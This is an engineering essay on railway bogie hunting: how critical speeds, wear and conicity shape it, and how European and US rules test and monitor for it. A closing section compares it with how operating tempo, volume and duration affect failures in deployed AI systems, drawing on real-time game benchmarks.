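A bifurcation diagram plots these numbers, with speed on the horizontal axis and the size of the swing on the vertical axis. Steady running is a line along the bottom. It is solid up to 180 km/h and dashed at higher speeds, where steady running is still possible in theory but the slightest disturbance ends it. Hunting is a solid curve that starts at 150 km/h and continues to higher speeds. A dashed curve, the threshold, runs from the start of the hunting curve down to the bottom line at 180 km/h.

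On perfectly smooth track, this vehicle would not begin to hunt until it reached 180 km/h. If it then slowed down, it would keep hunting until it reached 150 km/h. Whether it hunts at 165 km/h therefore depends on whether it sped up or slowed down to reach that speed, a property called hysteresis. The lower speed, 150 km/h, is the nonlinear critical speed, the lowest at which hunting can continue once a large enough disturbance has started it.

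Real diagrams can be more complicated. Gao, Li and colleagues slowly raised and lowered the speed of a simulated bogie and found many speed ranges where several motions were possible at the same speed. Polach and Kaiser found that a double-decker coach with certain yaw dampers could run steadily, hunt with only its front bogie or hunt with both bogies, all at the same speed. True and Jensen's bogie with realistic wheels could start swaying chaotically from 46.7 m/s (168 km/h), which is below its linear critical speed. The swaying was too large for their model to describe properly, so the calculation shows only that some kind of violent motion can occur there.

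The onset is not always a single jump. *Advances and Challenges in the Hunting Instability Diagnosis of High-Speed Trains*, a review by Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), describes monitoring data in which trains typically hunted mildly, within the official limits, before they hunted severely. A gradual onset would explain this better than the jump given by the short equation with a positive α.

### True's case against a single critical speed

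Hans True, a mathematician at the Technical University of Denmark, described the practical consequences in *Does a critical speed for railroad vehicles exist?* (1994). When a vehicle accelerates in a track test, the sideways shaking of the bogie increases so suddenly that an engineer can identify the speed at which this happens to within about 3 km/h. This apparent critical speed is hard to reproduce, and in most cases it varies from line to line, even with a well-defined wheel profile and first-class track. When the vehicle coasts down without braking, hunting usually stops at a lower speed than the one at which it started, sometimes considerably lower. True concludes that no vehicle has a single speed above which hunting starts and below which it stops, however accurately engineers measure the friction and the track.

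He proposes that railways accept or reject vehicles by the nonlinear critical speed instead. He defines this as the lowest speed at which any stable motion other than steady running exists, over the whole range of friction, track gauge and other conditions the vehicle may meet.

To find this speed, True starts a simulation above the linear critical speed, where hunting develops by itself, and then reduces the speed very gradually so that the simulated vehicle stays in its limit cycle. At some speed the oscillation suddenly disappears. The engineer repeats the run for each combination of conditions and takes the lowest of these speeds. True advises against starting below the linear critical speed with one large push, because nobody knows in advance which pushes lead to hunting. If the motion dies away, a different push might still have caused hunting.

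He gives results for three versions of a bogie:

| Friction coefficient | Distance between axles | Nonlinear critical speed | Linear critical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.15 m | 94.5 mph (152 km/h) | 109.1 mph (176 km/h) |
| 0.30 | 2.15 m | 87.8 mph (141 km/h) | 107.8 mph (173 km/h) |
| 0.15 | 3.2 m | 106.4 mph (171 km/h) | 123.1 mph (198 km/h) |

True's unit "mls/h" must mean miles per hour, since True and Jensen's metric figures for the same type of bogie convert to 92 and 112 mph.

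The gap between the two speeds ranges from 14.6 to 20 mph. The first two rows differ only in friction, roughly that of a wet rail and a dry one. Doubling the friction hardly changes the linear critical speed but lowers the nonlinear one by almost 7 mph. At 90 mph, hunting could persist in this bogie on the dry rail but not on the wet one. A linear calculation would show a margin of more than 17 mph in both cases. True adds that a design change can even raise one critical speed while lowering the other.

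A strict lower limit matters most for vehicles that run on many different tracks. Designers can tune a high-speed train to the few lines it serves, but a North American freight car may run anywhere on the continent, over track in any state of wear, so they cannot tune it to all those conditions.

The number of runs this method requires grows quickly with the number of conditions. Four conditions with ten values each require 10,000 runs. True calls this the most serious problem, and he accepts that the answer applies to the real vehicle only as far as the model is accurate. The evidence from real vehicles is encouraging but limited. In a later article, *Recent advances in the fundamental understanding of railway vehicle dynamics* (2006), True reports that the nonlinear critical speed corresponds well with the speeds at which hunting begins in track tests. In *Influence Factors on Critical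 Speed Hysteresis in Railway Vehicles* (2003), Chung and Shim compared an old and a new passenger car of almost the same structure and checked their calculations on a full-scale roller rig. They found that predicting the hysteresis precisely requires including worn wheel profiles and the deterioration of the suspension.

The linear critical speed is quick to calculate and marks the point beyond which steady running cannot last, so True's call for the industry to abandon it altogether seems to go too far. It is dangerous as a safety limit, though, because it errs by being too high. Bustos and colleagues state that a linear model always gives a higher critical speed than a nonlinear model of the same bogie and can make engineers overconfident. "Always" is slightly too strong, because True mentions a case in which the two speeds are equal.

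### What a test with small disturbances misses

In Polach and Kaiser's simulations, the speed at which a coach began hunting depended on the size of the disturbance. They ran the coach over a single sideways kink in otherwise perfect track and checked whether the swaying died out. They found the nonlinear critical speed with an 8 mm kink, then repeated the runs with a 0.5 mm kink. Wherever the coach still ran steadily above that critical speed, they enlarged the kink step by step until the coach hunted. Testing with only the small kink would have put the safe speed too high.

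Measuring how quickly small swings die away does not solve this problem, because it gives only the linear critical speed, and the vehicle in the earlier table could hunt at a speed 30 km/h lower.

Rough track makes large disturbances more common, which helps explain why hunting starts at different speeds on different lines. In simulations by Kritikakos and colleagues, track much rougher than the level that needs attention under maintenance rules lowered the onset of hunting from 437 to 429 km/h for the same vehicle.

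Between the two critical speeds, a vehicle runs steadily until it meets a large enough bump, so the distance it covers also matters. If a line has one such bump every 1,000 km, a 100 km test will probably miss it, but a year of service will not. A longer test would help, as would a short test with a deliberate large disturbance.

Once hunting has started, smooth track does not stop it. At 175 km/h, a disturbance of only 1.7 mm starts the vehicle in the table hunting, but its swings would then have to shrink from 7.8 mm to below 1.7 mm before they died away. True similarly calls it a curious fact, in *A Review on the Linear and Nonlinear Critical Speeds* (2013), that hunting is more robust than steady running. A driver who felt hunting begin at 175 km/h would have to slow to 150 km/h to end it. Overloaded computer systems can get stuck in a similar way, which engineers call a metastable failure.

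### How wear moves the threshold

Wear can greatly lower both critical speeds. *Experimental and Numerical Investigation of Bogie Hunting Instability for Railway Vehicles* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from sensors fitted to a Chinese metro vehicle that had run 380,000 km since its wheels were last reprofiled (cut back to their original shape on a lathe). A new wheel of this type has an equivalent conicity of about 0.1 for a 3 mm swing. Wear had hollowed out the middle of the tread and raised the conicity to more than 0.6. By the formula for a single wheelset, a sixfold rise in conicity would reduce a critical speed of 200 km/h to 82 km/h.

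The vehicle made a normal run with stops along a 41 km line, at up to 100 km/h, and hunted for about 22 minutes in total. The bogie frame swayed about five times a second with sideways accelerations above 1 g, and the sideways force on the wheelset exceeded the Chinese safety limit. The swaying made the brake calipers swing until they struck the wheels. Between the two spells of hunting, the vehicle ran through tight curves at no more than 80 km/h and did not hunt. That suggests a threshold between 80 and 100 km/h, though the curves may also have made a difference.

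Zheng and colleagues then built a computer model that closely reproduced the measured motion. When they gave the simulated vehicle new wheels, the hunting at 100 km/h disappeared. They recommend reprofiling the wheels every 350,000 km and note that engineers often overlook the stability of metro vehicles because these vehicles run slowly. A slow vehicle can still hunt if its critical speed falls below its service speed.

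High-speed trains have the same problem. *Study of Resonance between Bogie Hunting and Carbody Mode via Field Measurements* reports an equivalent conicity of 0.55 for a worn wheel on a worn rail, although the working part of the tread had lost at most 1.1 mm. Conicity does not depend only on the depth of wear. In *Typical wheel–rail profile change rules and matching characteristics of high speed railway*, Hou, Liu and Hu (2022) followed 384 wheels on six Chinese high-speed trains for two years. Conicity rose with wear when the worn band on the tread was narrow but hardly changed when the band was wide.

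Equivalent conicity alone does not determine the critical speed. Polach and Kaiser tried their coach with two pairs of wheel and rail shapes that had the same equivalent conicity for a 3 mm swing but behaved differently for larger and smaller swings. With the same yaw dampers, hunting was possible from a little under 300 km/h with one pair and from just under 200 km/h with the other.

Suspensions also change with age. *Research on the evolution law of dynamic performance of CR400BF EMU train* (Cheng, Wen and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements on another Chinese high-speed train, the CRH380B, after 1.2 million km. The joints that connect its axle boxes to the bogie frame should have a stiffness of 120 million newtons per metre, but measurements ranged from 74.5 to 163 million. This spread lowered the train's critical speed.

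Their own results for the newer CR400BF are more reassuring. In simulations at 350 km/h, the average peak sideways acceleration of the bogie changed by less than 1.5 per cent over 2.9 million km of service. But they had no damper measurements for the highest mileage and assumed values within 15 per cent of the specification. The simulations therefore show that the train can stay stable for years if its dampers stay close to specification, but whether they do is part of what a test of ageing needs to find out.

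### Body sway at lower speeds

Flatter treads reduce conicity, which can raise the critical speed, but very low conicity can cause a different fault. Zheng and colleagues distinguish bogie hunting, a rapid swaying of the bogie at high conicity, from carbody hunting, a slow swaying of the whole vehicle body that usually occurs at low conicity. Carbody hunting mainly makes the ride uncomfortable, although it can sometimes threaten safety.

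The body of a vehicle rests on soft springs and naturally sways slowly, often about once per second. By Klingel's formula, a wheelset with a conicity of 0.025 swings once every 23.3 m of track, so it swings once per second at 84 km/h. Near that speed, the wheels and the body can drive each other's motion. At higher speeds, the wheels swing too fast for the body to follow, and the ride may improve. Wheelsets with steeper treads swing at the body's natural rate at a lower speed, where the creep forces resist sideways motion more strongly. The Derby team's two-axle wagons had a low-speed instability of this general kind.

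Carbody hunting tends to appear when the wheel tread is newly cut, and bogie hunting when it is worn. Liang, Sun and colleagues describe a train whose body began to sway after its wheels were reprofiled, because reprofiling had moved the profile towards the flange and lowered the conicity. They also describe an intercity train on which low conicity and weakened yaw dampers together greatly reduced stability within a certain range of speeds.

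When trains repeatedly sway at the same place, they also wear the sides of the two rails alternately, and the uneven rails make later trains sway more.

A run at top speed can miss carbody hunting, because the vehicle may accelerate through the speeds at which it occurs in a few seconds. To find both kinds of hunting, testers have to hold the vehicle at a range of speeds, with wheel treads of both low and high conicity. Railway test rules therefore specify conicity as well as speed.

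## How railways test above service speed and watch for hunting in service

A European acceptance test controls the speed, track, wheel shape and load, since hunting depends on all four. The International Union of Railways' *Testing and approval of railway vehicles* (2005), which engineers call UIC 518, describes one such test in detail. It requires runs over real track for approval and does not accept simulation instead. The European standard EN 14363 covers much of the same material.

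### Speed, track, wheels and load

The main test for hunting is an overspeed test, in which the vehicle runs above the highest speed allowed in service. On straight track and very gentle curves, it must exceed that limit by 10 per cent or 10 km/h, whichever is greater. A wagon meant for 80 km/h therefore runs at 90 km/h, and a coach meant for 200 km/h runs at 220 km/h. The driver may be up to 5 km/h above or below the target.

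Testers choose a route that ordinary trains use, with track in a condition that suits the vehicle's intended speed. They divide it into at least 25 sections totalling at least 10 km. Each section is 250 m long, or 500 m for vehicles with a speed limit above 220 km/h. The test for hunting uses only the straight and gently curving parts of the route. Testers check the forces on the wheels and track in separate runs through sharper curves.

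Testers can use wheels that have worn in service or been cut on a lathe to a worn shape. They can also use new wheels, but the approval is then provisional. It becomes final if wear in service raises the equivalent conicity by no more than 50 per cent or 0.05. For a wheel that had a conicity of 0.10 in the test, both limits allow a rise to 0.15. By the formula for a single wheelset, that rise lowers the critical speed by 18 per cent, but the test ran only 10 per cent above the service limit. Suppose a coach for 200 km/h has a critical speed of 225 km/h on new wheels. It passes at 220 km/h, but after this much wear its critical speed is 184 km/h. Testing on worn wheels is therefore safer.

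Testers run passenger coaches empty and with a normal load, and freight wagons empty and full. If a vehicle rides on air springs, they repeat the runs with the springs deflated. They put the vehicle near the rear of the train with a loose coupling, which leaves it freer to sway, and run it in both directions where possible. The rail must be dry, which was the harder condition in True's calculations.

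### Sensors, filter and limit

For a new vehicle, the normal method uses wheelsets fitted with force sensors, which measure how hard each wheel pushes sideways and downwards on the rail. Accelerometers record the movement of the body and the bogie frames. UIC 518 permits a simpler method for many conventional vehicles. For example, a coach with two-axle bogies and a speed limit of up to 200 km/h needs only accelerometers.

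The recordings contain jolts from the track as well as any hunting, so engineers first filter them to keep only frequencies within 2 Hz of the one at which the vehicle hunts. For a vehicle that hunts at 5 swings per second, the filter keeps 3 to 7 Hz. Outside that band, it weakens the signal by a factor of about 16 for each doubling or halving of the frequency. The engineers therefore have to know the vehicle's hunting frequency roughly before they can test for hunting.

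They then calculate the root mean square (r.m.s.), a measure of the typical size of an oscillation, over 100 m stretches of the route, with a new stretch starting every 10 m. At 220 km/h a vehicle covers 100 m in 1.6 seconds, enough time for about eight swings at 5 Hz. One jolt has little effect on an average over that distance, but sustained swaying raises it.

Every one of these values must stay below half the limit for a single sideways push. For passenger vehicles, that limit in kilonewtons is

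**10 + P/3**

where *P* is the load on the axle, also in kilonewtons. An axle carrying 150 kN, or about 15 tonnes, may push sideways with up to 60 kN, so the limit for hunting is an r.m.s. of 30 kN. A smooth oscillation with that r.m.s. peaks at 42 kN. A vehicle can therefore fail for hunting even if every push is 30 per cent weaker than the code allows for a single one.

When a test uses only accelerometers, the limit on bogie frame acceleration is half of (12 − *M*/5) m/s², where *M* is the mass of the bogie in tonnes. For a 5-tonne bogie, the limit is 5.5 m/s², or 0.56 g.

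### Wheels steep enough to hunt

A vehicle can pass at any speed if its wheels are flat enough. Schirmer and Aho (2013), in *Specific Procedures for Running Dynamics*, a document of the European Railway Agency, therefore set minimum conicities for tests under EN 14363. These apply where testers use track with only one rail inclination, the angle at which the rails lean inwards. UIC 518 requires tests at two inclinations for vehicles in international traffic, since the lean changes how wheel and rail fit together. On at least two sections of the track, the equivalent conicity must reach these values:

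| Vehicle's maximum speed | Minimum equivalent conicity |
|---|---|
| Over 60 and up to 140 km/h | 0.50 |
| Over 140 and up to 200 km/h | 0.40 |
| Over 200 and up to 230 km/h | 0.35 |
| Over 230 and up to 250 km/h | 0.30 |

The test is harder for faster vehicles, even though they are tested at lower conicities. By the single-wheelset formula, a wheelset needs a yaw spring almost twice as stiff to stay stable at 250 km/h with a conicity of 0.30 as it does at 140 km/h with a conicity of 0.50.

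At least two other sections must have a conicity below 0.05, to check whether flat treads make the body sway slowly. At least half of all sections must have a conicity between 0.15 and 0.25 at some swing amplitude between 2 and 4 mm. A vehicle therefore has to be stable on steep, moderate and nearly flat wheels.

UIC 518 has the same four conicity figures but uses them as ceilings, and it adds ceilings of 0.25 for speeds up to 280 km/h and 0.15 for speeds up to 350 km/h. If a vehicle hunts on a section of track where the conicity was above the ceiling for the speed, testers may disregard that section, but they must record the values in their report. A train could therefore hunt at 300 km/h on a section with a conicity of 0.2 and still pass.

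Wear can raise conicity above either set of figures. The Chinese metro vehicle that hunted at up to 100 km/h had a conicity above 0.6, and a worn wheel and rail on a Chinese high-speed line had 0.55. A metro vehicle could meet the European minimum of 0.50 and still hunt once its wheels were that worn. A pass under these rules is evidence of stability only while maintenance keeps the conicity within the tested range.

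### Finding the threshold in steps

American engineers have also deliberately raised the speed until a vehicle hunted. *Vehicle Track Interaction Truck Hunting* (Leary, 1989) describes a federal programme at a test centre in Pueblo, Colorado. The programme tested a coal hopper and an 89-foot flat car for road trailers, similar in type to the empty car that derailed at Brockville. Earlier tests had used different tracks and vehicles, which made their results hard to compare. Leary's team used one straight, dry stretch of track in good condition and varied the load, wheels and trucks.

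Each series began at 30 mph and usually rose in steps of 5 mph to a maximum of 70 mph. Accelerometers on the axle bearings measured sideways acceleration, and the engineers filtered out everything above 15 Hz. They ended a series early if the peak-to-peak acceleration repeatedly reached 1.0 g.

The empty flat car with steep wheels began hunting within a range of 5 mph, and a test that stopped at 40 mph would have missed it. At 40 mph the car's vibration was weak and had no dominant frequency. At 42 mph it swayed regularly at 2.7 swings per second, and at 45 mph the wheels were running continuously from flange to flange.

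The onset moved when the team changed the vehicle:

| Vehicle | Conicity | Approximate onset of hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Empty flat car | 0.35 | 40–42 mph |
| Empty flat car, constant-contact side bearings | 0.35 | 52 mph |
| Empty flat car | 0.15 | 55 mph |
| Flat car with two trailers | 0.35 | 70 mph |
| Empty hopper | 0.35 | 47 mph |
| Hopper one-third full | 0.35 | 62 mph |
| Empty hopper, constant-contact side bearings | 0.35 | 65–67 mph |
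| Empty hopper | 0.15 | None up to 70 mph |

Side bearings sit between the truck and the car body, on either side of the pivot. Constant-contact side bearings always press on the body, which makes it harder for the truck to swivel. A heavier load also raised the speed at which hunting began. The hopper ran steadily at 70 mph when it was two-thirds full, so testing only full cars would have missed hunting in empty ones.

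The single-wheelset formula predicts these changes fairly well. Lowering the conicity from 0.35 to 0.15 should raise the flat car's threshold from 41 to about 63 mph, and the measured threshold was 55 mph. The hopper's should rise from 47 to 72 mph, just beyond the top test speed, which would explain why it did not hunt. Leary also compared the tests with a computer model of the whole car, which matched the empty flat car well but underestimated how much the trailers raised the threshold. Nobody had measured the stiffness and friction of the actual trucks, so the model used typical values.

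Hunting also seemed to make the hopper harder to pull. At 50 mph, the hunting car took about 350 pounds of force to pull, while the same car with constant-contact side bearings, which did not hunt at that speed, took 90. Hunting takes energy from the train's forward motion, which would explain the extra force. But the car with flatter wheels did not hunt either, and it still took 220 pounds. Leary also warns that wind probably affected the readings.

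No car came close enough to derailing to end the programme. A wheel can climb the rail if the ratio of sideways to downward force on it is too high, and Leary calculated a critical ratio of 0.83 for the steep wheels. The highest ratio was 0.62 for the flat car, at 45 mph, and 0.73 for the hopper, at 50 mph. But the ratio rose with speed, and the track was nearly ideal.

### The American speed margin

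American law also requires an overspeed test for passenger trains meant to run faster than 90 mph, freight trains meant to run faster than 80 mph, and slower trains that take curves unusually fast. The test is in section 213.345 of the federal rules. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety in the United States, revised both the test and the measure of hunting in *Vehicle/Track Interaction Safety Standards; High-Speed and High Cant Deficiency Operations* (2013).

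Until 2013, a vehicle had to stay within the safety limits at speeds up to 10 mph above its intended maximum. The Administration then cut this margin to 5 mph, reasoning that better speed displays and controls had made the larger margin too conservative. That is a good argument if the margin is there to cover a driver who goes slightly too fast, but it does not account for wear, which lowers the speed at which hunting begins even if the driver keeps to the limit.

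| Top speed in service | Test speed under UIC 518 | American test speed before 2013 | American test speed since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 km/h (99 mph) | 176 km/h | 176 km/h | 168 km/h |
| 200 km/h (124 mph) | 220 km/h | 216 km/h | 208 km/h |
| 300 km/h (186 mph) | 330 km/h | 316 km/h | 308 km/h |

A vehicle with a service speed of 200 km/h could pass its test with a critical speed only just above the test speed. By the single-wheelset formula, its critical speed would fall to 200 km/h if its conicity rose by 21 per cent after the European test, or by 8 per cent after the current American test.

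A test with a small speed margin also does little to reveal hunting that needs a large disturbance to start. One of True's bogies had a linear critical speed of 109.1 mph, but hunting could persist at speeds down to 94.5 mph. If a railroad wanted to run it at 100 mph, the current test would take it to 105 mph, where it could run steadily on smooth track. In service, a bad enough bump at 100 mph could start it hunting. A test at 110 mph would exceed the linear critical speed, so even small disturbances would grow.

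Sometimes the test train cannot go fast enough. One test of a freight truck stopped at 106.5 mph because the locomotive could go no faster. With a margin of 5 mph, that run could support a service limit of 101.5 mph at most. The Federal Railroad Administration's proposed requirements for faster freight trucks cover service at up to 125 mph, which would call for a test at 130 mph.

### A stricter measure of hunting

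The 2013 revision lowered the limit on truck movement from 0.4 g to 0.3 g. Under section 213.333, a truck is hunting if the r.m.s. of its sideways acceleration exceeds this limit for more than two seconds. At five swings per second, 0.3 g corresponds to a smooth sway of about 4 mm to each side.

The change followed tests of the Acela, Amtrak's fast train between Washington and Boston. In a mild curve at high speed, test instruments recorded rapid sideways oscillations of a coach's truck frame, but the permanent sensors that the rules required on each truck did not respond. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded from its own analyses that the lower limit would better identify excessive hunting. The two-second condition keeps brief vibrations from counting.

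The revision also moved the accelerometer, which must now be as near to an axle as practicable. A hunting truck turns from side to side as well as shifting sideways. When it turns about its centre, the middle of the frame hardly moves, so an accelerometer there can miss the start of hunting.

A limit on single peaks can also miss sustained swaying of the car body. During tests of the MARC-III, a double-deck commuter car, the body sometimes swayed strongly and repeatedly at higher speeds, although no swing exceeded the limit. Engineers traced this to a component in the truck and corrected it. At other times, brief jolts exceeded the limit although the forces between wheel and rail were safe. The Administration therefore relaxed the limits for single jolts and added one for sustained swaying. In passenger cars, the body's r.m.s. sideways acceleration may not stay above 0.10 g for more than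 four seconds.

### Simulating the worst permitted track

A test run covers only the track as it is that day. For new vehicle types that will run faster than 110 mph, the American rules therefore require a computer simulation on the worst track the rules allow, called minimally compliant analytical track (MCAT). Engineers also simulate the vehicle on a measured stretch of its intended route. The rules still require real runs with accelerometers and force-measuring wheelsets.

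MCAT has nine sections, each with a different fault at or near its permitted limit. The track narrows in one section and widens in another. Others have single or repeated bumps and sideways kinks, a sudden twist, or a dip combined with a sideways shift. Engineers repeat the simulation with different speeds, wheel profiles and track widths.

One section of the track is meant to start hunting. Its rails bend sideways with a wavelength of 10 feet and an amplitude of a quarter of an inch (6.4 mm), according to the text of the rules on the website CustomsMobile. This is much rougher than a well-kept test track. In the example vehicle with critical speeds of 150 and 180 km/h, a 5.1 mm swing was enough to start hunting at 151 km/h. A 6.4 mm bend in the rails does not necessarily make the wheels swing by 6.4 mm, but a simulation with a large disturbance is more likely to reveal this kind of hunting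 than a smooth run at the same speed.

In one such simulation, the Administration modelled the Acela's power car at 130 mph in a curve, on track with both vertical and sideways faults. Some combinations produced unsafe forces even though each fault was within its own limit, so the 2013 revision added a limit for the two together. In another simulation, an Acela coach took a curve at 160 mph over a sudden twist in the track, and one of its wheels lost more than 85 per cent of its normal load for longer than the rules allow.

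The results depend on the model, and the railroad's report has to compare the simulated forces or accelerations with those measured on the track. North Carolina's transport department doubted that checking a model would be quicker or cheaper than measuring the forces directly. The Administration agreed to let railroads use either method for new vehicles that run at up to 110 mph.

### What a pass does not guarantee

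A vehicle that passes its tests on one line may run badly on another. Tests of the Acela at a well-maintained facility did not reveal problems that later appeared on its own route, the Northeast Corridor. UIC 518 states that its test does not necessarily cover the worst conditions a vehicle will meet locally, such as sharply curved mountain lines, and calls for extra checks where track or operating conditions are worse than those in the code.

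Amtrak objected when the Administration proposed new tests whenever an approved vehicle moved to another route. It argued that two tracks in the same legal class are by definition identical, and that it might have to retest a train if a state extended a line by five miles. The Acela's history is strong evidence against the first point. A track class only limits the severity of individual faults, and MCAT cannot include every combination of faults that a real route may have. The final rule still exempts previously approved vehicles from new tests on new routes at up to 110 mph, if they do not take curves unusually fast. At higher speeds, they need new runs with accelerometers.

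A pass also does not automatically apply to a vehicle of nearly the same design. NJ Transit, a commuter railroad, asked to skip the force measurements for the Comet V car, arguing that its trucks and suspension were nearly identical to those of the Comet IV, which had run at 100 mph for many years. The Administration found enough differences to require tests with accelerometers, and the two cars behaved differently.

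The same vehicle may give different results when tested again. Leary notes that earlier hunting tests under seemingly similar conditions had produced incompatible data, and suggests that the cause was small differences in wear, friction, track width and spring stiffness, which are hard to see but can act together. Each of these can also change after approval, and a failed damper can make an approved vehicle hunt on a line where it has run steadily for years, so fast trains need monitoring in service as well.

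### Alarms and slowing down

Section 238.227 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Suspension system*, requires American passenger trains to run without hunting at every speed they use. If hunting does occur, the railroad must act at once to prevent a derailment. The section does not prescribe a particular sensor for ordinary trains.

In the United States, trains designed to run faster than 125 mph need a permanent accelerometer on every truck. Section 238.427, as given in FindLaw's *Suspension system* (last updated in January 2025), requires an alarm to alert the engineer (driver) when a truck begins to hunt. The engineer must then slow to at least 5 mph below the speed at which the hunting stopped.

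The choice of that speed matters because the example vehicle began to hunt at 175 km/h but stopped only when it had slowed to 150 km/h. Slowing to 5 mph (8 km/h) below the speed at which hunting began would leave it still hunting at 167 km/h. Slowing to 5 mph below the speed at which hunting stopped brings it to 142 km/h, where a new bump cannot restart the hunting unless the vehicle or track deteriorates.

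The alarm comes after hunting has begun. At 150 mph, a train travels about 130 m in the two seconds that must pass before the motion counts as hunting. The rule also leaves out many vehicles that hunt. It does not require a sensor on a freight car like the one at Brockville, although such a car can hunt at less than half the speed of an Acela.

Railroads must also make regular measurements on fast lines, with at least one vehicle of each type. Above 125 mph, they measure car body movement four times a week and truck movement twice every 60 days. Until 2013 they had to measure both every day, but the data suggested that less frequent checks were enough. After two years or a million miles, a railroad can ask to stop the periodic truck measurements, but the permanent sensors on the fastest passenger trains keep operating.

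Either the train or the track may cause a high reading. Amtrak described an Acela coach with a bad damper that had recorded 57 separate alarms along the line. The Administration had proposed that railroads restrict speeds after such readings until they had taken corrective action. Amtrak pointed out that this one coach would have slowed trains on a large part of the Northeast Corridor, including those of other railroads. The final rule instead requires corrective action "as necessary". This avoids slowing other trains because of one faulty coach, but it relies on staff to find the cause.

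### Estimating how close a train is to hunting

Kritikakos and colleagues designed their method so that a sensor could show how close a train is to hunting, letting the driver slow down before hunting begins. In their simulations, hollow-worn wheels lowered the onset of hunting from 437 to 398.8 km/h, so a fixed warning at, say, 410 km/h would come too early for a vehicle in nominal condition and too late for one with worn wheels. An estimate based on the vehicle's motion could adapt to either condition.

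The method's overall accuracy was 97.08 per cent, and 13 of its 14 errors occurred on worn track:

| Condition | Onset of hunting | Runs in the correct band |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 437.0 km/h | 120 of 120 |
| Weakened suspension | 417.7 km/h | 120 of 120 |
| Hollow-worn wheels | 398.8 km/h | 119 of 120 |
| Worn track | 428.9 km/h | 107 of 120 |

The method also needs more equipment and steadier running than the alarm. It uses 22 accelerometers on one vehicle, whereas the American rule requires one per truck, or two on a typical coach. The speed must stay almost constant for 80 seconds, during which a train at 350 km/h covers nearly 8 km. The simulated runs were all on straight track, but on a real line a train may brake, enter a curve or reach rougher track before the estimate is ready.

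The same research group has also worked on detecting hunting just after it starts, and reports an average delay of 0.2 seconds with no false alarms. That is much shorter than the two seconds in the American rule. The method does not require an estimate of the remaining margin, but it cannot warn the driver before hunting begins.

The method is weaker on worn track because rough track pushes the wheels closer to their flanges, and the fitted model becomes less accurate as the swings grow. The model does not apply at all once a flange touches the rail. The estimate of the track's shape, which the method also needs, gets worse for the same reason. Warnings would be most useful on rough track, because a vehicle is most likely to meet a disturbance there that is large enough to start hunting below its linear critical speed.

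## Tempo, volume and duration in the use of AI systems

An AI system in service usually works faster than it did in testing, handles far more requests and runs for longer at a stretch. A failure that appears only after release may come from any of these changes, but only one caused by the faster pace resembles hunting.

### Three quantities

Operating tempo is the pace of a system's actions, including how many copies run at once and how quickly outputs return as inputs. Volume is the total number of queries or actions, however fast they come. Duration is how long one run or task continues without a restart. A restart clears whatever the run has built up, such as the conversation so far or the files an agent has created.

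Suppose ten copies of an agent each take six actions a minute for eight hours. The volume is 28,800 actions, and the duration of each run is 2,880 actions. If the operator restarts every copy once an hour, the volume and tempo stay the same but the duration falls to 360 actions. If the operator instead runs one copy for eight hours a day over ten days, restarting it each morning, the volume and duration are the same as in the original setup, but only one copy runs at a time.

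On a railway, tempo corresponds to speed, and volume corresponds to the total distance a fleet covers. Duration corresponds roughly to the distance a vehicle has run since the workshop last reprofiled its wheels, because wear builds up until reprofiling removes it.

### Replaying a task at half the pace

To find out whether a failure depends on tempo, testers can replay the same tasks at half the pace, with the same starting conditions and number of actions. The failure depends on tempo if it disappears, and on volume or duration if it remains. To separate those two, testers can do a second replay with the same total number of actions but frequent restarts of the system. A failure that depends on duration should then disappear, while one that depends only on volume should be as common as before.

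Something in the test has to keep its normal speed, because if the agent and everything around it slowed down together, the same events would happen in the same order and the result could not change. Halving a train's speed makes a difference because its mass and springs stay the same. For an AI system, the fixed part might be the time the model needs to answer, a website's time limit or the speed at which a person can read. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) defines time pressure by the fixed interval at which the environment updates, whether or not the agent has chosen an action. A shorter interval means more pressure.

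Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, give an example from the video game Snake. The snake moved every 667 milliseconds, but the model took 824 milliseconds to choose a left turn. The turn was safe when the model received the position, but the snake had moved on by the time the turn took effect, and it hit a deadly decoy. At half the pace, with a move every 1,333 milliseconds, the same answer would have arrived in time.

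The researchers ran the same 60 tasks, ten in each of six games, at four clock settings. One model, Jev, picks from a list of permitted actions in about half a second. The other, GPT-6.1-sol, reasons for about 19 seconds before it answers. Averaging their scores over the six games gives these results, where 100 means reaching a set target in every game:

| Game clock | Jev | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
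| Paused while the model answers | 28.3 | 43.9 |
| Normal speed | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times normal speed | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| Twice normal speed | 6.6 | 1.5 |

Slowing the game from twice normal speed to normal speed is a half-pace test. Jev's score doubles, so some of its failures depend on tempo. GPT-6.1-sol's score does not change, but its failures depend on tempo too, since it does far better when the game pauses. It is so slow that it loses at either speed, just as a train with a critical speed of 95 km/h hunts at both 200 and 100 km/h. Testers should therefore slow the task much further, or pause it, before they rule out tempo as a cause.

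Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, ran a similar test on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning a live auction. To remove differences between the companies' servers, they charged each model time according to the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it generated. The delay before an action takes effect is

**Δt = n / (Bf)**

where *n* is the number of tokens, *f* the number of screenshots the model can receive per second and *B* the number of tokens it can generate between screenshots. With one screenshot per second and *B* at 64, an answer of 320 tokens takes effect after 5 seconds. With *B* at 128, it takes 2.5 seconds. Doubling *B* therefore has the same effect as halving the pace of the task. Four of the models completed these percentages of the tasks:

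| Model | B = 32 | B = 64 | B = 128 | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 22 | 24 | 58 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 44 | 56 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 54 | 58 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 34 | 32 | 42 |

When *B* rose from 64 to 128, the number of tasks Kimi-K3 completed rose from 12 to 29, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by one. Repeated real-time runs of the same model sometimes differed by five or six tasks, so small differences mean little. Even with no delay, every model failed at least 38 per cent of the tasks, so delay cannot explain those failures.

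Two cases suggest that a slower pace may prevent some failures but not others. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds to move but spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates. At half the pace, it would have had 20 seconds. In a booking task, GPT-5.6 Sol closed a cancelled cruise, and an update then reopened it. The model received the new screen but left the cruise open. More time might not have helped, since the model already had the information it needed.

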